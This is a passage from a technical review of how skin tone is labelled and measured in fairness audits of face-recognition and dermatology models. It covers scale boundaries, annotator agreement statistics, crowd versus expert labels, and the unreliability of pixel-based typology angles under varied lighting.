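Suppose the auditor divides the scale in the middle and counts shades 6 to 10 as dark. The dark group has 34 mistakes among 400 people, or 8.5%, compared with 2% for the light group. The measured gap is 6.5 percentage points.

If the dark group starts at shade 7 instead, it has 30 mistakes among 200 people, or 15%, while the light group still has 2%. The gap is now 13 points, twice as large as before, although the program, photographs and labels are the same. It was smaller before because including the 200 people in shade 6 lowered the dark group's error rate. Starting the dark group at shade 8 would raise the gap again, to about 17 points.

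An error gap between light and dark skin means little unless the auditor says where dark skin begins. Published studies differ on this. *Gender Shades* counted Fitzpatrick type IV as darker. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning*, which presented a program for checking whether medical teaching materials show enough dark skin, grouped type IV with the lighter types because earlier studies of such materials had focused on types V and VI.

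An official grouping makes studies easier to compare, but people in different groups can still have similar skin pigmentation. For pulse oximeters, the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed grouping the Monk shades as 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. When Diamantidis and colleagues applied these groups to their patients, 67% of the middle group overlapped with the lightest group in measured pigmentation, and 63% overlapped with the darkest.

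### Why age is easier to regroup

Age bands are just as arbitrary. A face-recognition program that works badly for people over 70 will show a smaller gap if the oldest band starts at 60 instead of 70. But an auditor who knows people's ages in years can try both bands, or plot the error rate for every age, and a second auditor who prefers other bands can redo the analysis. They lose this flexibility when annotators record only age bands, as FACET's did.

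Skin-tone scale labels are like age bands in that an auditor cannot use them to divide a category further. Pixel values and instrument readings are continuous, like age in years, so an auditor can regroup them freely. But unlike a date of birth, these measurements depend on the lighting or the device.

Labels from different scales are also hard to combine. In one of the conversion tables that circulate online, Monk shade 5 covers the darkest part of Fitzpatrick type III and the lightest part of type IV. *Gender Shades* split its groups between those two types. An auditor repeating that split with Monk labels would have to put everyone in shade 5 in one group, and some of them would be in the wrong one. The problem isn't minor, since 44% of people in FACET have at least one vote for shade 5.

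A better conversion table wouldn't reliably translate Monk shades into Fitzpatrick types, because the Fitzpatrick questions are about sunburn, and two people with the same Monk shade can truthfully report different types. The only reliable way to get labels on a second scale is to label the people again using that scale. This may be impossible if the dataset's owner has withdrawn the photographs or the auditor can't reach the people who provided the original labels.

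The steps on a skin-tone scale also differ in size, whereas a year of age is always the same length. On the Fitzpatrick colour chart that Bernat and colleagues examined, each step from type I to type IV was about 10 units of lightness, but the step from V to VI was about 30. Averages of type numbers can therefore mislead. Suppose types IV, V and VI had lightness (L\*) values of 50, 40 and 10. A dataset split evenly between IV and VI would have an average type of V but an average lightness of 30, which is 10 units darker than type V.

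An increase in errors "per step" means different things on different scales because the steps differ in size. In Cook and colleagues' self-rating experiment, one Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 units of measured lightness and one Monk step to 7.4. If errors rose steadily as skin got darker, an audit with Fitzpatrick labels would find about twice as large an increase per step as one with Monk labels. Cook and colleagues used 2,517 face readings to design a ten-shade scale with even steps in lightness, but it is too new to help with existing datasets.

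### Gender and the people left out

Gender categories have no order, so an auditor has no boundary to move. The difficulty is instead in deciding which categories to include, and the usual mistake is to leave some people out.

In their skin-tone research, Cook and colleagues excluded volunteers who hadn't given their gender as female or male, or who had given their race as "other", because there were too few of them to analyse. This removed about 100 people from each experiment. Thong and colleagues tested programs that offer only two answers for gender, and warned that such programs harm transgender and non-binary people. An audit limited to these two groups can report equal accuracy for women and men but contain no information about anyone else.

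Small groups are harder to handle for gender than for skin tone, because a small gender group has no neighbouring group to merge with. If shade 10 has only 20 people, an auditor can merge it with shade 9 and get a rougher but still meaningful result, since both groups have dark skin. Merging non-binary people with women or with men would put them in a category they have rejected, so the auditor has to find more participants or state that the audit doesn't cover non-binary people.

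### Signs of a poor choice

An empty or nearly empty group is the easiest warning sign to spot, and either the sample or the scale can cause it. Gordon and colleagues also used a ten-shade scale, and nobody's label fell in its two highest shades, which stand for the darkest skin. Only three of the 102 students were Black, so a different scale wouldn't have helped much. A scale can cause an empty group when it includes a shade lighter or darker than any real skin. Even when a group is well filled, the people in it may not have skin that matches the shade. About 10% of the people in FACET have votes for MST 1, though hardly anyone's skin is that light, which suggests that annotators use the shade to mean "very light" rather than as an exact match.

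A gap that disappears when the boundary moves is another warning sign. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, found one in a model they had trained to predict whether annotators would call a woman's face attractive. They chose this label for illustration because it is known to be biased. They subtracted the share of all 84,602 faces that the model labelled attractive from the share in each group. With the cuts at L\* = 60 and a hue angle of 55°, the difference for one of the four groups was close to zero, so that group seemed to be at no disadvantage.

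They then had a program search for a better way to divide the faces into four groups. For each division it tried, the program squared each group's score, weighted the square by the group's share of the faces, and added up the results. It kept the division with the highest total. The new group in the same corner of the colour chart scored about −0.2, which means the model called its members attractive 20 percentage points less often than average.

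Searching for cuts that produce large differences will turn up larger ones, and some could be due to chance. Shilova and colleagues checked for this by applying the new cuts to a second photo collection. The weighted total there was 0.102, compared with 0.082 for the old cuts and 0.105 for cuts chosen for that collection, so the pattern seems real, at least for this model. An auditor who can't run such a check should choose the boundary before looking at the results, or publish the error rate and number of people for every shade so that readers can move the boundary themselves.

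Where the dark group starts can even change which program looks fairer. Suppose a rival to the invented program above also makes mistakes on 2% of people in shades 1 to 5, but on 12% in shade 6 and 10% in shades 7 to 10. If dark starts at shade 6, the rival's gap is 9 points and the first program's is 6.5, so the rival looks worse. If dark starts at shade 7, the rival's gap is 5.5 points and the first program's is 13, so the rival looks better.

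The same can happen when an auditor switches from lightness to hue. Thong and colleagues tested three face-recognition models on 1,000 pairs of photographs, asking each model whether the two showed the same person:

| Model | Accuracy gap, light vs dark (points) | Accuracy gap, red vs yellow (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| FaceNet | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Dlib | 0.7 | 1.1 |

ArcFace has the largest gap by lightness and the smallest by hue. Thong and colleagues report that all three models did better on red skin than on yellow, but they seem to have swapped ArcFace's two figures. ArcFace's results for the four combined groups imply 95.1% for red skin and 95.4% for yellow, the reverse of what they printed.

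The ranking by lightness also depends on only a few pairs. The percentages for dark skin are based on 285 pairs, of which ArcFace got 16 wrong, FaceNet 17 and Dlib 18. ArcFace made the fewest mistakes on dark skin but has the largest gap because it outperformed the other two by more on light skin. It would have had the smallest gap of the three if it had got two more dark pairs right.

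## Labelling by human annotators

Most of the computer-vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed relied on people to judge skin tone from pictures. The labels depend on who the annotators are, what they see and how many of them label each picture, but many of the 50 papers omitted such details. Ten didn't describe the labelling process, eight didn't name the scale, and seven didn't make clear who the annotators were. In seven papers the dataset's creators did the labelling, and only two of those explained how. Four papers used racial terms as skin-tone categories, including one that divided people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

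### Measuring agreement

Auditors rarely have a true value to check a label against, so they usually test whether different annotators label the same images the same way. This is *inter-rater reliability*. The simplest measure is the share of images on which two annotators agree, but it can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. In this invented example, two annotators sort 100 people into light and dark:

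| | Even groups | Few dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose light | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first chooses dark | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses dark | 5 | 5 |
| Both choose dark | 45 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

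With even groups, each annotator calls half the people dark. Random labels in those proportions would agree 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In the other column, each annotator calls only 5% of people dark. Random labels would then agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The annotators in the second column agree on 90% of people, but they never both label the same person dark-skinned. If each annotator labelled these people for a separate audit, the two dark-skinned groups would contain entirely different people. Dark-skinned groups are often small, so an auditor who reports only the percentage of agreement can miss this.

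On a scale with many shades, plain kappa treats a one-shade disagreement as no better than a nine-shade one. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Another common measure, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), treats the shades as numbers and compares two kinds of variance (the average squared distance from the mean):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance among labels of the same person)

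An ICC of 1 means that everyone who labels a person picks the same shade. The ICC falls when annotators disagree more, but also when the people in the pictures have more similar skin tones.

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can look contradictory for this reason. One annotator labelled 3,564 people on the Monk scale, and two others checked 1,000 of them, 100 for each shade. Pairs of annotators chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time, but they were within one shade 88% of the time and the ICC was very high, at 0.939.

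The high ICC comes partly from the even spread of shades. When equal numbers of people have each of ten shades, the variance between people is 8.25, so an ICC of 0.939 implies a variance of only about 0.54 among labels of the same person. If equally consistent annotators labelled a dataset split evenly among shades 3, 4 and 5, the variance between people would be 0.67 and the ICC would drop to about 0.55. An auditor therefore can't assume that an ICC from a balanced test set applies to a dataset in which most people have similar skin tones.

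### Experts or paid annotators

Schumann and colleagues could compare annotators' choices with Ellis Monk's. Their reference set, MST-E, has 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people who cover all ten shades, in varied poses and lighting. Monk gave each person a shade and chose the image that showed it best. The researchers then paired each chosen image with one of the same person in worse light.

Five photographers in India and five in the United States labelled Monk's chosen images, mixed in with 31 other pictures. About a week later, when they were less likely to remember their first answers, they labelled the badly lit versions. The median label from the Indian photographers was within one shade of Monk's for 88.9% of the people pictured, and the American median was for 83.4%.

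Schumann and colleagues then hired professional annotators with no special expertise in photography or skin, and trained them to use the scale. Each image received labels from 25 annotators, five each in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. Within each country, the ICC across all the images of a person was between 0.86 and 0.94. The median label across all five countries was within one shade of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, so the annotators did at least as well as the photographers.

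"Within one shade" is a fairly loose test. Someone picking at random would pass it about 28% of the time on the Monk scale and about 44% of the time on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. The average distance between the annotators' median and Monk's label was 0.78 of a shade, which suggests that the median was more often one shade off than exactly right. Labels this accurate are good enough to show whether a dataset includes a wide range of skin tones, but a one-shade error could put someone near the boundary between two groups in the wrong group.

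Dermatologists are the usual experts for Fitzpatrick labels. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, had three of them label 460 pictures of skin conditions, 320 from textbooks and 140 from online atlases. They compared these labels with those of two crowds, from the labelling companies Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and with those of an algorithm that computes the individual typology angle from pixels. The results for the textbook pictures were:

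| Comparison | Same type (%) | Within one type (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dermatologists | 50–55 | 92–94 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI's crowd and a dermatologist | 48–58 | 91–94 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs' crowd and a dermatologist | 38–43 | 79–88 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Algorithm and a dermatologist | 27–40 | 69–76 | 0.52–0.57 |

Two dermatologists labelling the same pictures chose different skin types almost half the time. Scale AI's crowd agreed with each dermatologist about as well as the dermatologists agreed with each other. However, the crowd's label for each picture combined at least 378 answers, while each dermatologist gave one, so the result doesn't show that a single crowd worker is as good as a dermatologist.

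Crowds do worse on difficult pictures. In a larger collection of 16,577 images, the two crowds' labels differed by more than one type on 9% of the pictures where both had chosen a type. The dermatologists labelled 70 of these disputed pictures, and their labels correlated with each other at 0.59 to 0.66 and with the crowds' labels at 0.32 to 0.63. On 70 pictures where the crowds had roughly agreed, the crowds matched the dermatologists as well as the dermatologists matched each other. It therefore makes sense to have a crowd label every picture and experts review the disputed ones, although the experts will often disagree about those too.

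Neither group can reliably work out a clinical Fitzpatrick type from a picture. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a crowd to estimate the type from magnified photographs of skin, then compared the answers with types that dermatologists had assigned after asking patients about burning and tanning. The crowd was right 55.8% of the time. It did best on type VI (79.6%) and type I (74.2%) and worst on type IV (36.1%), which is next to the boundary that *Gender Shades* used between lighter and darker skin.

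### Annotators from different countries

The Indian and American photographers disagreed most clearly about one person, whom Monk had assigned shade 6. The Indian photographers chose shades from 3 to 5, and the Americans chose shades from 5 to 7. By itself, this is weak evidence of a national difference. Schumann and colleagues compared the two groups' labels for 36 images, two of each of 18 people, and found only three statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about two. But two of the three involved this person, in images that the photographers had labelled a week apart.

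The larger experiment gives better evidence. Labels from the five countries differed significantly, both on the 19 people and on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of ordinary photographs. But each country's median was less than one shade from Monk's label on average, so any two countries' medians must have been less than two shades apart on average.

Differences between annotators from different countries can change the group that a person is assigned to. The US Food and Drug Administration's proposed groups, for example, have a boundary between shades 4 and 5. If Indian annotators' median for someone is 4 and American annotators' median is 6, an audit will put that person in the lightest group if it uses the Indian labels and in the middle group if it uses the American ones.

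Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators in each of at least five regions. They also suggest, more tentatively, hiring annotators from the region where people will use the system. These recommendations conflict, and the better choice depends on what the audit is meant to show. If it measures how a product treats people whom others in Ghana see as dark-skinned, local annotators are a sensible choice. If it compares products across countries, the same mix of annotators should label all the pictures. Auditors may be tempted to save money by hiring in only one country, since annotators earned about $6 an hour in India and $19 in Hungary.

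There is less evidence that annotators' own skin tone affects their ratings. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to rate their own skin and other people's. Their ratings leaned very slightly towards their own tone, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. About 78% of the participants were White, so the experiment had little chance of detecting any difference in how darker-skinned annotators rate.

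### What annotators see

In the same experiment, Barrett and colleagues varied the task. Each participant labelled six pictures, which were either portraits or close-ups of skin conditions. They used either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, with either the lightest or the darkest shade first. They marked the lightest and darkest plausible values on a continuous line instead of choosing one shade. The width of this range measured each person's uncertainty, separately from disagreement between people.

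Participants agreed more about portraits than about close-ups. Neither the choice of scale nor the order of its shades significantly affected agreement. Order did affect uncertainty, and people generally marked narrower ranges when the scale started with the darkest shade. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order made participants think more carefully. Uncertainty also differed significantly between the two scales for portraits, but not overall. The study used only 23 pictures, so these effects may not hold for other images.

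Portraits may be easier to label because they help annotators judge the lighting, but they also reveal a person's apparent race. Barrett and colleagues warn that seeing race could explain some of the extra agreement between annotators. People readily agree about perceived race. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), two human raters who classified it reached a kappa of 0.892. An annotator who can't decide between two shades can use race to choose, and other annotators will probably make the same choice.

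Several studies, including Cook and colleagues' camera experiment, suggest that such shortcuts affect the shade people choose. Schumann and colleagues cite other research in which the race observers inferred affected the skin tone they perceived, and a study in which observers' political allegiance affected how they saw the skin tone of biracial candidates. Agreement between annotators can't reveal this kind of bias, because annotators who share it will agree more.

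Matias and colleagues gave their annotators a ten-page protocol that told them not to infer skin tone from race. They also showed annotators reference faces in different lighting next to the photographs of the person being labelled. Instructions may not stop a bias that annotators don't notice, so it also helps to hide names and captions that suggest someone's ethnicity.

Cropping the picture to bare skin removes more of these cues but makes the task harder. Cu and colleagues showed three annotators separate crops of each patient's forehead and cheeks. On the Monk scale, weighted kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.64, 0.36 and 0.30. Annotators also rated the right cheek about 0.3 of a shade darker than the forehead. As a compromise, Schumann and colleagues showed their annotators a close-up alongside the full picture, and the annotators recorded which part of the body they had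 used.

Screens are another source of error. Schumann and colleagues note that a monitor's settings can change how skin looks, and Cu and colleagues' annotators all used their own computers. Training may help annotators deal with poor lighting in the photograph. After Schumann and colleagues' training, the paid annotators' median was 0.78 of a shade from Monk's label in both good and bad light. But the experiment had no untrained crowd for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

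### When annotators shift together

Correlation measures whether two sets of labels rise and fall together, so it ignores any constant difference between them. If one annotator always chooses a shade one step darker than another does, their labels correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

This can change an audit's result. The invented program above had a gap of 13 percentage points when the dark group started at shade 7. If a second annotator labelled everyone one shade darker, the 200 people in shade 6 would join the dark group. The gap would fall to 6.5 points, although both annotators had ranked people in almost the same order.

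Real annotators in Cu and colleagues' study also largely agreed on who was darker than whom, even though weighted kappa was as low as 0.29 for one pair of annotators. Kendall's W, which compares only how annotators rank people and equals 1 when their rankings are identical, was 0.90 for the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.85 for the Monk scale.

In Groh and colleagues' study, the Centaur Labs crowd tended to choose lighter skin types than the Scale AI crowd. Centaur Labs' labels correlated with the dermatologists' labels about as well as Scale AI's did, but a smaller share of them matched exactly. In the larger collection, both crowds gave a Fitzpatrick type to about 15,200 images and disagreed on roughly half of them. Centaur Labs' label was the lighter one in 76% of these disagreements. With the *Gender Shades* split, Scale AI's labels would put 4,788 images in the darker group, and Centaur Labs'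 would put 3,750.

Some versions of the ICC also ignore a constant difference between annotators. Matias and colleagues used one of these, but they also report Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences. Alpha was 0.935, almost the same as the ICC, so their annotators can't have differed much on average.

Agreement statistics cannot detect an error that all the annotators share. Weir and colleagues had raters compare patients' skin with the Monk scale in the clinic, where two raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.75. Ratings from photographs taken in ordinary white light were on average 0.70 of a shade lighter than the in-person ratings. With filters that cut glare from the skin, they were 0.15 of a shade darker. A team that worked only from the white-light photographs could agree almost perfectly and still label most people too light. An auditor can find such an error only by comparing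 the team's labels with an outside source, such as ratings made in person, Monk's reference labels or instrument readings.

### How many labels to collect

If annotators' errors are independent, averaging several labels cancels some of them out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k labels from the reliability r of a single one:

reliability of k labels = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

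With a single-label reliability of 0.6, three labels give 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82, and ten give 6 / 6.4, or about 0.94. Each extra label helps less than the one before:

| Labels per image | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.97 |

Groh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged random samples of labels from Scale AI's crowd, who had not had to pass a test. The average's correlation with one dermatologist's labels was 0.74 with three labels, 0.84 with twelve and about 0.86 with 24, and it levelled off near 0.88. These figures fit a single-label reliability of about 0.45. The correlation stayed below 1 because extra labels reduce random errors but not lasting differences between how the crowd and the dermatologist see skin.

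Schumann and colleagues say that three labels per image is the usual number. They recommend ten when the lighting is poor or its quality is unknown, and think five are probably enough for good images. Based on their figures, random error alone is not a strong reason to collect ten. The lowest single-label ICC in any country, on the badly lit images, was 0.82. By the formula, three such labels would already reach 0.93, and ten would reach 0.98. The better reason for ten labels is that they can come from five regions. Ten labels from one country would cancel out individual mistakes but keep any shift that its annotators share.

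Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on their paid annotators. If every face received its full 25 labels, they bought about 2.2 million labels at 35 cents each. At that price, collecting ten labels instead of three for each of the roughly 50,000 people in FACET would cost about $120,000 more.

The formula is also useful for comparing studies, because some report the reliability of a single label and others that of an average. Cu and colleagues' ICC of 0.66 on the Fitzpatrick scale is for the average of three annotators, which implies a reliability of about 0.39 for a single annotator. Schumann and colleagues' figures of 0.86 to 0.94 are already for single annotators, so the difference between the two studies is larger than it first appears. Part of it probably comes from the range of skin tones in the pictures, since MST-E covers the whole Monk scale and about half of Cu and colleagues'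 patients were White.

### Combining the labels

Schumann and colleagues took the median of the labels, which limits the effect of a single outlying label. For the labels 4, 4, 5, 5 and 9, the mean is 5.4 and the median is 5. But the labels 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7 also have a median of 5, although this person is much harder to place on the scale. FACET publishes every vote, which preserves the difference between these two cases.

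Centaur Labs collected more labels for harder pictures. Labelling could stop once one skin type had three more votes than any other. If no type had that lead after 20 votes, Centaur Labs used the most common one. Annotators' votes counted only after they had matched reference labels on at least 40% of 25 images, and they had to stay above 40% on their latest 50. The threshold is low because even dermatologists often disagree.

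Such a test keeps out people who click at random, but it can also favour annotators who share the reference expert's habits. Groh and colleagues let annotators object to a label, and in 12 cases they were confident that the dermatologist's reference label was wrong. In five of these, a second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the label was off by one skin type.

Using a single annotator makes a dataset more consistent and avoids the problem of combining labels. Matias and colleagues labelled most of their dataset this way. But if the annotator tends to choose lighter shades than other people do, the whole dataset will be shifted towards lighter shades, and researchers can't detect the shift from the labels of people who were labelled only once.

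### Agreement on gender, age and race

Neither FACET nor FHIBE provides agreement figures for gender and age that can be fairly compared with those for skin tone, and such figures are hard to find elsewhere. Perceived race is a closer comparison, because annotators judge it from the same kind of picture.

Measured agreement between annotators is much lower for skin tone than for race, but most of the difference could come from the number of categories. Matias and colleagues found 38.8% exact agreement on a scale of ten shades. If one annotator uses all ten equally often, chance agreement is 10%, which gives an unweighted kappa of only about 0.32. The two raters who labelled race in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* reached a kappa of 0.892.

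Merging the shades into two groups, light and dark, makes the comparison fairer. Only one of the scale's nine borders lies between labels that are one shade apart, and two lie between labels that are two shades apart. In Matias and colleagues' check, about 49% of pairs of labels were one shade apart and 12% were further apart. If those 12% were all two shades apart, a border would, on average, separate about 8% of the pairs. Annotators would then agree on light or dark for about 92% of people. If the two groups were the same size, kappa would be about 0.84, not far below the figure for race. Agreement would be lower in a dataset with many people close to the border between the groups.

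Gender labels are much cheaper to get than skin-tone labels, because people often mention gender when they describe a picture. One dataset's instructions for caption writers include the example "a man is flying a kite". Researchers can therefore sort captioned images by words such as "man" and "woman" without hiring anyone, although these words record only how the person looked to the writer. When Schumann and colleagues searched a collection of 123,287 captioned images for descriptions of skin tone, they found 12, of which 11 mentioned dark skin and one mentioned pale skin.

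## Measuring skin tone with instruments, pixels and AI models

Human labels are expensive, while a program can average the skin pixels of a face for almost nothing. The program produces the same result every time it runs on the same file, but the colour of those pixels depends on much more than the person's skin.

### How a photograph mixes skin with light

When light falls on a face, the skin reflects a share of it. The camera collects some of the reflected light, depending on the lens opening, the shutter time and the sensitivity setting. Before any further processing, a pixel's value is roughly a product:

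pixel value = light × skin reflectance × camera exposure

The camera records only the product, so different combinations can produce the same pixel. In this table, 1 stands for normal light or normal exposure:

| Light | Skin reflectance | Exposure | Product | Lightness (L\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 61.7 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1 | 0.15 | 45.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 45.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 2 | 0.30 | 61.7 |

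A pixel may be dark because the skin is dark or because the light is dim. If one person's skin reflects 30% of the light and another's reflects 15%, their skin has the same pixel values when the lighter-skinned person is lit half as brightly. Doubling the exposure makes the darker-skinned person look as light as the first person in the table.

The same multiplication happens separately for red, green and blue, so a warm lamp makes skin look yellower. Most cameras also set the exposure automatically for the whole scene, so a face in front of a bright window comes out dark. They then try to remove the colour of the lamp, adjust the contrast and compress the file, in ways that vary between camera models.

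A person looking at a picture can judge the light from a white shirt or a grey wall, but a program that averages only the skin pixels does not use this information.

### The individual typology angle

Programs that turn pixel colours into skin-tone labels usually compute the individual typology angle (ITA). Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, list 54 papers on measuring skin type, and 31 of them used it. The formula is:

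ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

The division compares how far the skin's lightness is from 50 with how yellow the skin is. The arctangent turns the result into an angle, and the last factor converts it to degrees. Skin with a lightness of exactly 50 has an ITA of zero. Researchers usually divide the angle into six bands:

| Band | ITA (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55 |
| Light | 41 to 55 |
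| Intermediate | 28 to 41 |
| Tan | 10 to 28 |
| Brown | −30 to 10 |
| Dark | −30 or below |

Suppose the person with 30% reflectance has L\* = 61.7 and b\* = 18 in normal light. Then (61.7 − 50) / 18 is 0.65, which gives an angle of about 33 degrees, in the intermediate band.

If the light halves, L\* falls to 45.6. CIELAB uses cube roots of the light values, so b\* is multiplied by the cube root of one half, about 0.79, and falls to 14.3. The ratio (45.6 − 50) / 14.3 is then −0.31, which gives an angle of about −17 degrees. The person's classification has moved from intermediate to brown, skipping the tan band, although their skin has not changed. The hue angle stays the same because a\* shrinks by the same factor as b\*.

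Weir and colleagues report that the first four bands, from very light to tan, came from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry. Other researchers added the darker bands later. Cook and colleagues object that the formula ignores redness (a\*) and that there is no theoretical reason to measure lightness relative to 50.

### Nine cameras and a colormeter

Howard and colleagues measured how much skin tone in photographs differs from the person's actual skin tone. In May 2019, they photographed their 345 volunteers in Maryland with nine face-recognition cameras. Staff measured the skin color on each person's cheekbones with a colormeter the same day. The researchers also had pictures of the same people taken over the previous one to five years, and a webcam portrait of each person against a grey background. All the pictures were taken in one building with ordinary office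 lighting.

Even so, the L\* of the same person's face differed by an average of 38 or 39 units between their darkest and lightest pictures. Black and White volunteers in these pictures differed by only 13 units on average. One person's pictures varied in lightness almost as much as the skin of all the volunteers in Cook and colleagues' self-rating experiment.

Howard and colleagues then added controls and compared the results with the colormeter:

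| Pictures | Correlation with colormeter |
|---|---|
| Any camera, any day | 0.45 |
| Same day, adjusted for the camera | 0.78 |
| One webcam, adjusted for the grey background | 0.92 |

To adjust for differences between cameras, they subtracted the average face lightness in each camera's pictures from the lightness of each face in them, then added the average for all the cameras. This helped more than using only pictures from the same day. For the webcam portraits, they subtracted the lightness of the background from the lightness of the face, since the real background was the same for everyone.

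Both corrections need information that most photo collections lack. An auditor has to know which camera took each picture, and the cameras must have photographed similar groups of people. If one camera was used mainly in Ghana and another mainly in Hungary, subtracting each camera's average would remove much of the real difference in skin tone. Even the correlation of 0.92 shows only that the portraits ranked people in nearly the right order, not that their L\* values were correct.

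### Why Fitzpatrick type followed race

Howard and colleagues also used the colormeter readings to test the Fitzpatrick questionnaire. The volunteers chose one of six descriptions, from skin that always burns (type I) to skin that never burns and is "deeply pigmented" (type VI). Black volunteers most often chose type VI, and White volunteers type III.

Race predicted measured skin lightness better than Fitzpatrick type, which was assessed by questionnaire. Race alone accounted for 72% of the variation in lightness, and Fitzpatrick type alone for 48%. Together they accounted for 77%, so the questionnaire added little information beyond race.

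Self-reported Fitzpatrick type was useful mainly because it indicated a person's race. Someone who chose type VI was probably Black, and so probably had darker skin than most of the White volunteers. Within each racial group, the type volunteers chose was only weakly related to their measured skin lightness.

The sample probably exaggerates how well race predicts skin tone, because it included only two racial groups, whose skin barely overlapped in lightness. Race would probably predict skin tone much less accurately in a sample with many South Asian or Latino people.

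### Charts and a colorimeter in a clinic

Weir and colleagues compared several methods on 64 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, with 10 to 12 patients of each Fitzpatrick type. Two raters compared the patients' skin with the Monk scale and with the Pantone SkinTone Guide, which has 138 swatches that vary in pigment depth and undertone. They rated moles and other spots, and 11 areas of normal skin from the forehead to the sole of the foot. Only 47 patients have colorimeter readings because the instrument arrived late.

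| Method | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter (ITA) | three readings of the same place | 0.98 (ICC) |
| Monk scale | two raters | 0.75 (weighted kappa) |
| Pantone, depth of pigment | two raters | 0.45 (weighted kappa) |
| Pantone, undertone | two raters | 0.37 (weighted kappa) |

The Pantone results support the worry that people can't use very long charts reliably because the shades are too close together. The colorimeter's readings were much more consistent, but they could still all be wrong, since the two instruments in Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues' experiment differed by 36 degrees on average.

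The researchers also checked whether places with the same label had similar measured colours. They used an index that compares the spread within each group with the distance between groups. Lower values mean tighter, better-separated groups. The Monk scale scored 2.7, Pantone 7.6 and the Fitzpatrick scale 10.6. A second index was close to zero for all three, which means the groups overlapped heavily.

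The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Fitzpatrick scale because raters chose a Monk shade for each part of the body, but each patient had only one Fitzpatrick type. A patient's forehead and the sole of their foot therefore had the same type, even if their colours differed.

The choice of scale also affected an audit's results. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma detector on 587 pictures of skin spots that doctors had judged harmless. The detector's risk scores were similar across Fitzpatrick types except type VI, and across Monk shades except 8 and 9, which had higher scores on average. Scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types, so the researchers suggest that Monk labels may reveal bias better.

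But only 27 pictures had shade 8 and 11 had shade 9, whereas every Fitzpatrick type had at least 91. The statistic used, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, tends to be larger in small samples even when the groups don't really differ.

Weir and colleagues then computed ITA from close-up pictures of normal skin and compared it with the colorimeter's readings. They took the pictures through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, in four lighting modes. Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19, even though they calibrated the cameras' white balance. Lightness and yellowness both changed with the type of lighting.

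This result isn't directly comparable with Howard and colleagues' much higher correlation of 0.92, because a constant shift in colour can lower ICC but leaves a correlation unchanged. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* includes both sets of readings and 4,879 images, so other researchers can check whether adjusting for each device would help here as it did in Maryland.

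### ITA in uncontrolled photographs

Alipour and colleagues tested ITA under conditions closer to those of an ordinary image dataset. They cut 920 patches of healthy skin from a public collection of skin lesion photographs and computed the average ITA of each patch. They then treated the six ITA bands as Fitzpatrick types I to VI and compared the results with dermatologists' labels.

Only 22.9% of the patches got the right type. Labelling every patch type II would have been right 51.3% of the time. The averages show how little ITA separated the types:

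| Fitzpatrick type | Patches | Average ITA (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 110 | 49.0 |
| II | 472 | 44.9 |
| III | 277 | 42.9 |
| IV | 46 | 43.9 |
| V | 12 | 30.9 |
| VI | 3 | −19.2 |

The averages for types I to IV all fall in the light band. This is partly because Fitzpatrick type is a poor guide to skin colour, but that doesn't explain the largest errors. A type I patch in shadow had an ITA of −7 degrees, which is brown, and a type V patch in bright light or flash had an ITA of 59 degrees, which is very light.

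The data from Alipour and colleagues don't show that lighting affects ITA more in darker skin, as they also conclude. The averages for types V and VI are less certain mainly because there are so few patches. The reported margins of error imply that individual patches varied by a similar amount in each type from I to V, with standard deviations of roughly 25 to 29 degrees. The three type VI patches seem to come from a single photograph.

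The formula implies the opposite, at least for simple dimming. Halving the light shifts the angle by 50 degrees for the person in the earlier example, by about 42 degrees for lighter skin (L\* = 70, b\* = 15), and by only about 18 degrees for darker skin (L\* = 35, b\* = 12). The angle changes fastest when lightness is close to 50, so people with medium skin are the most likely to end up in the wrong band.

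### An automatic Monk label

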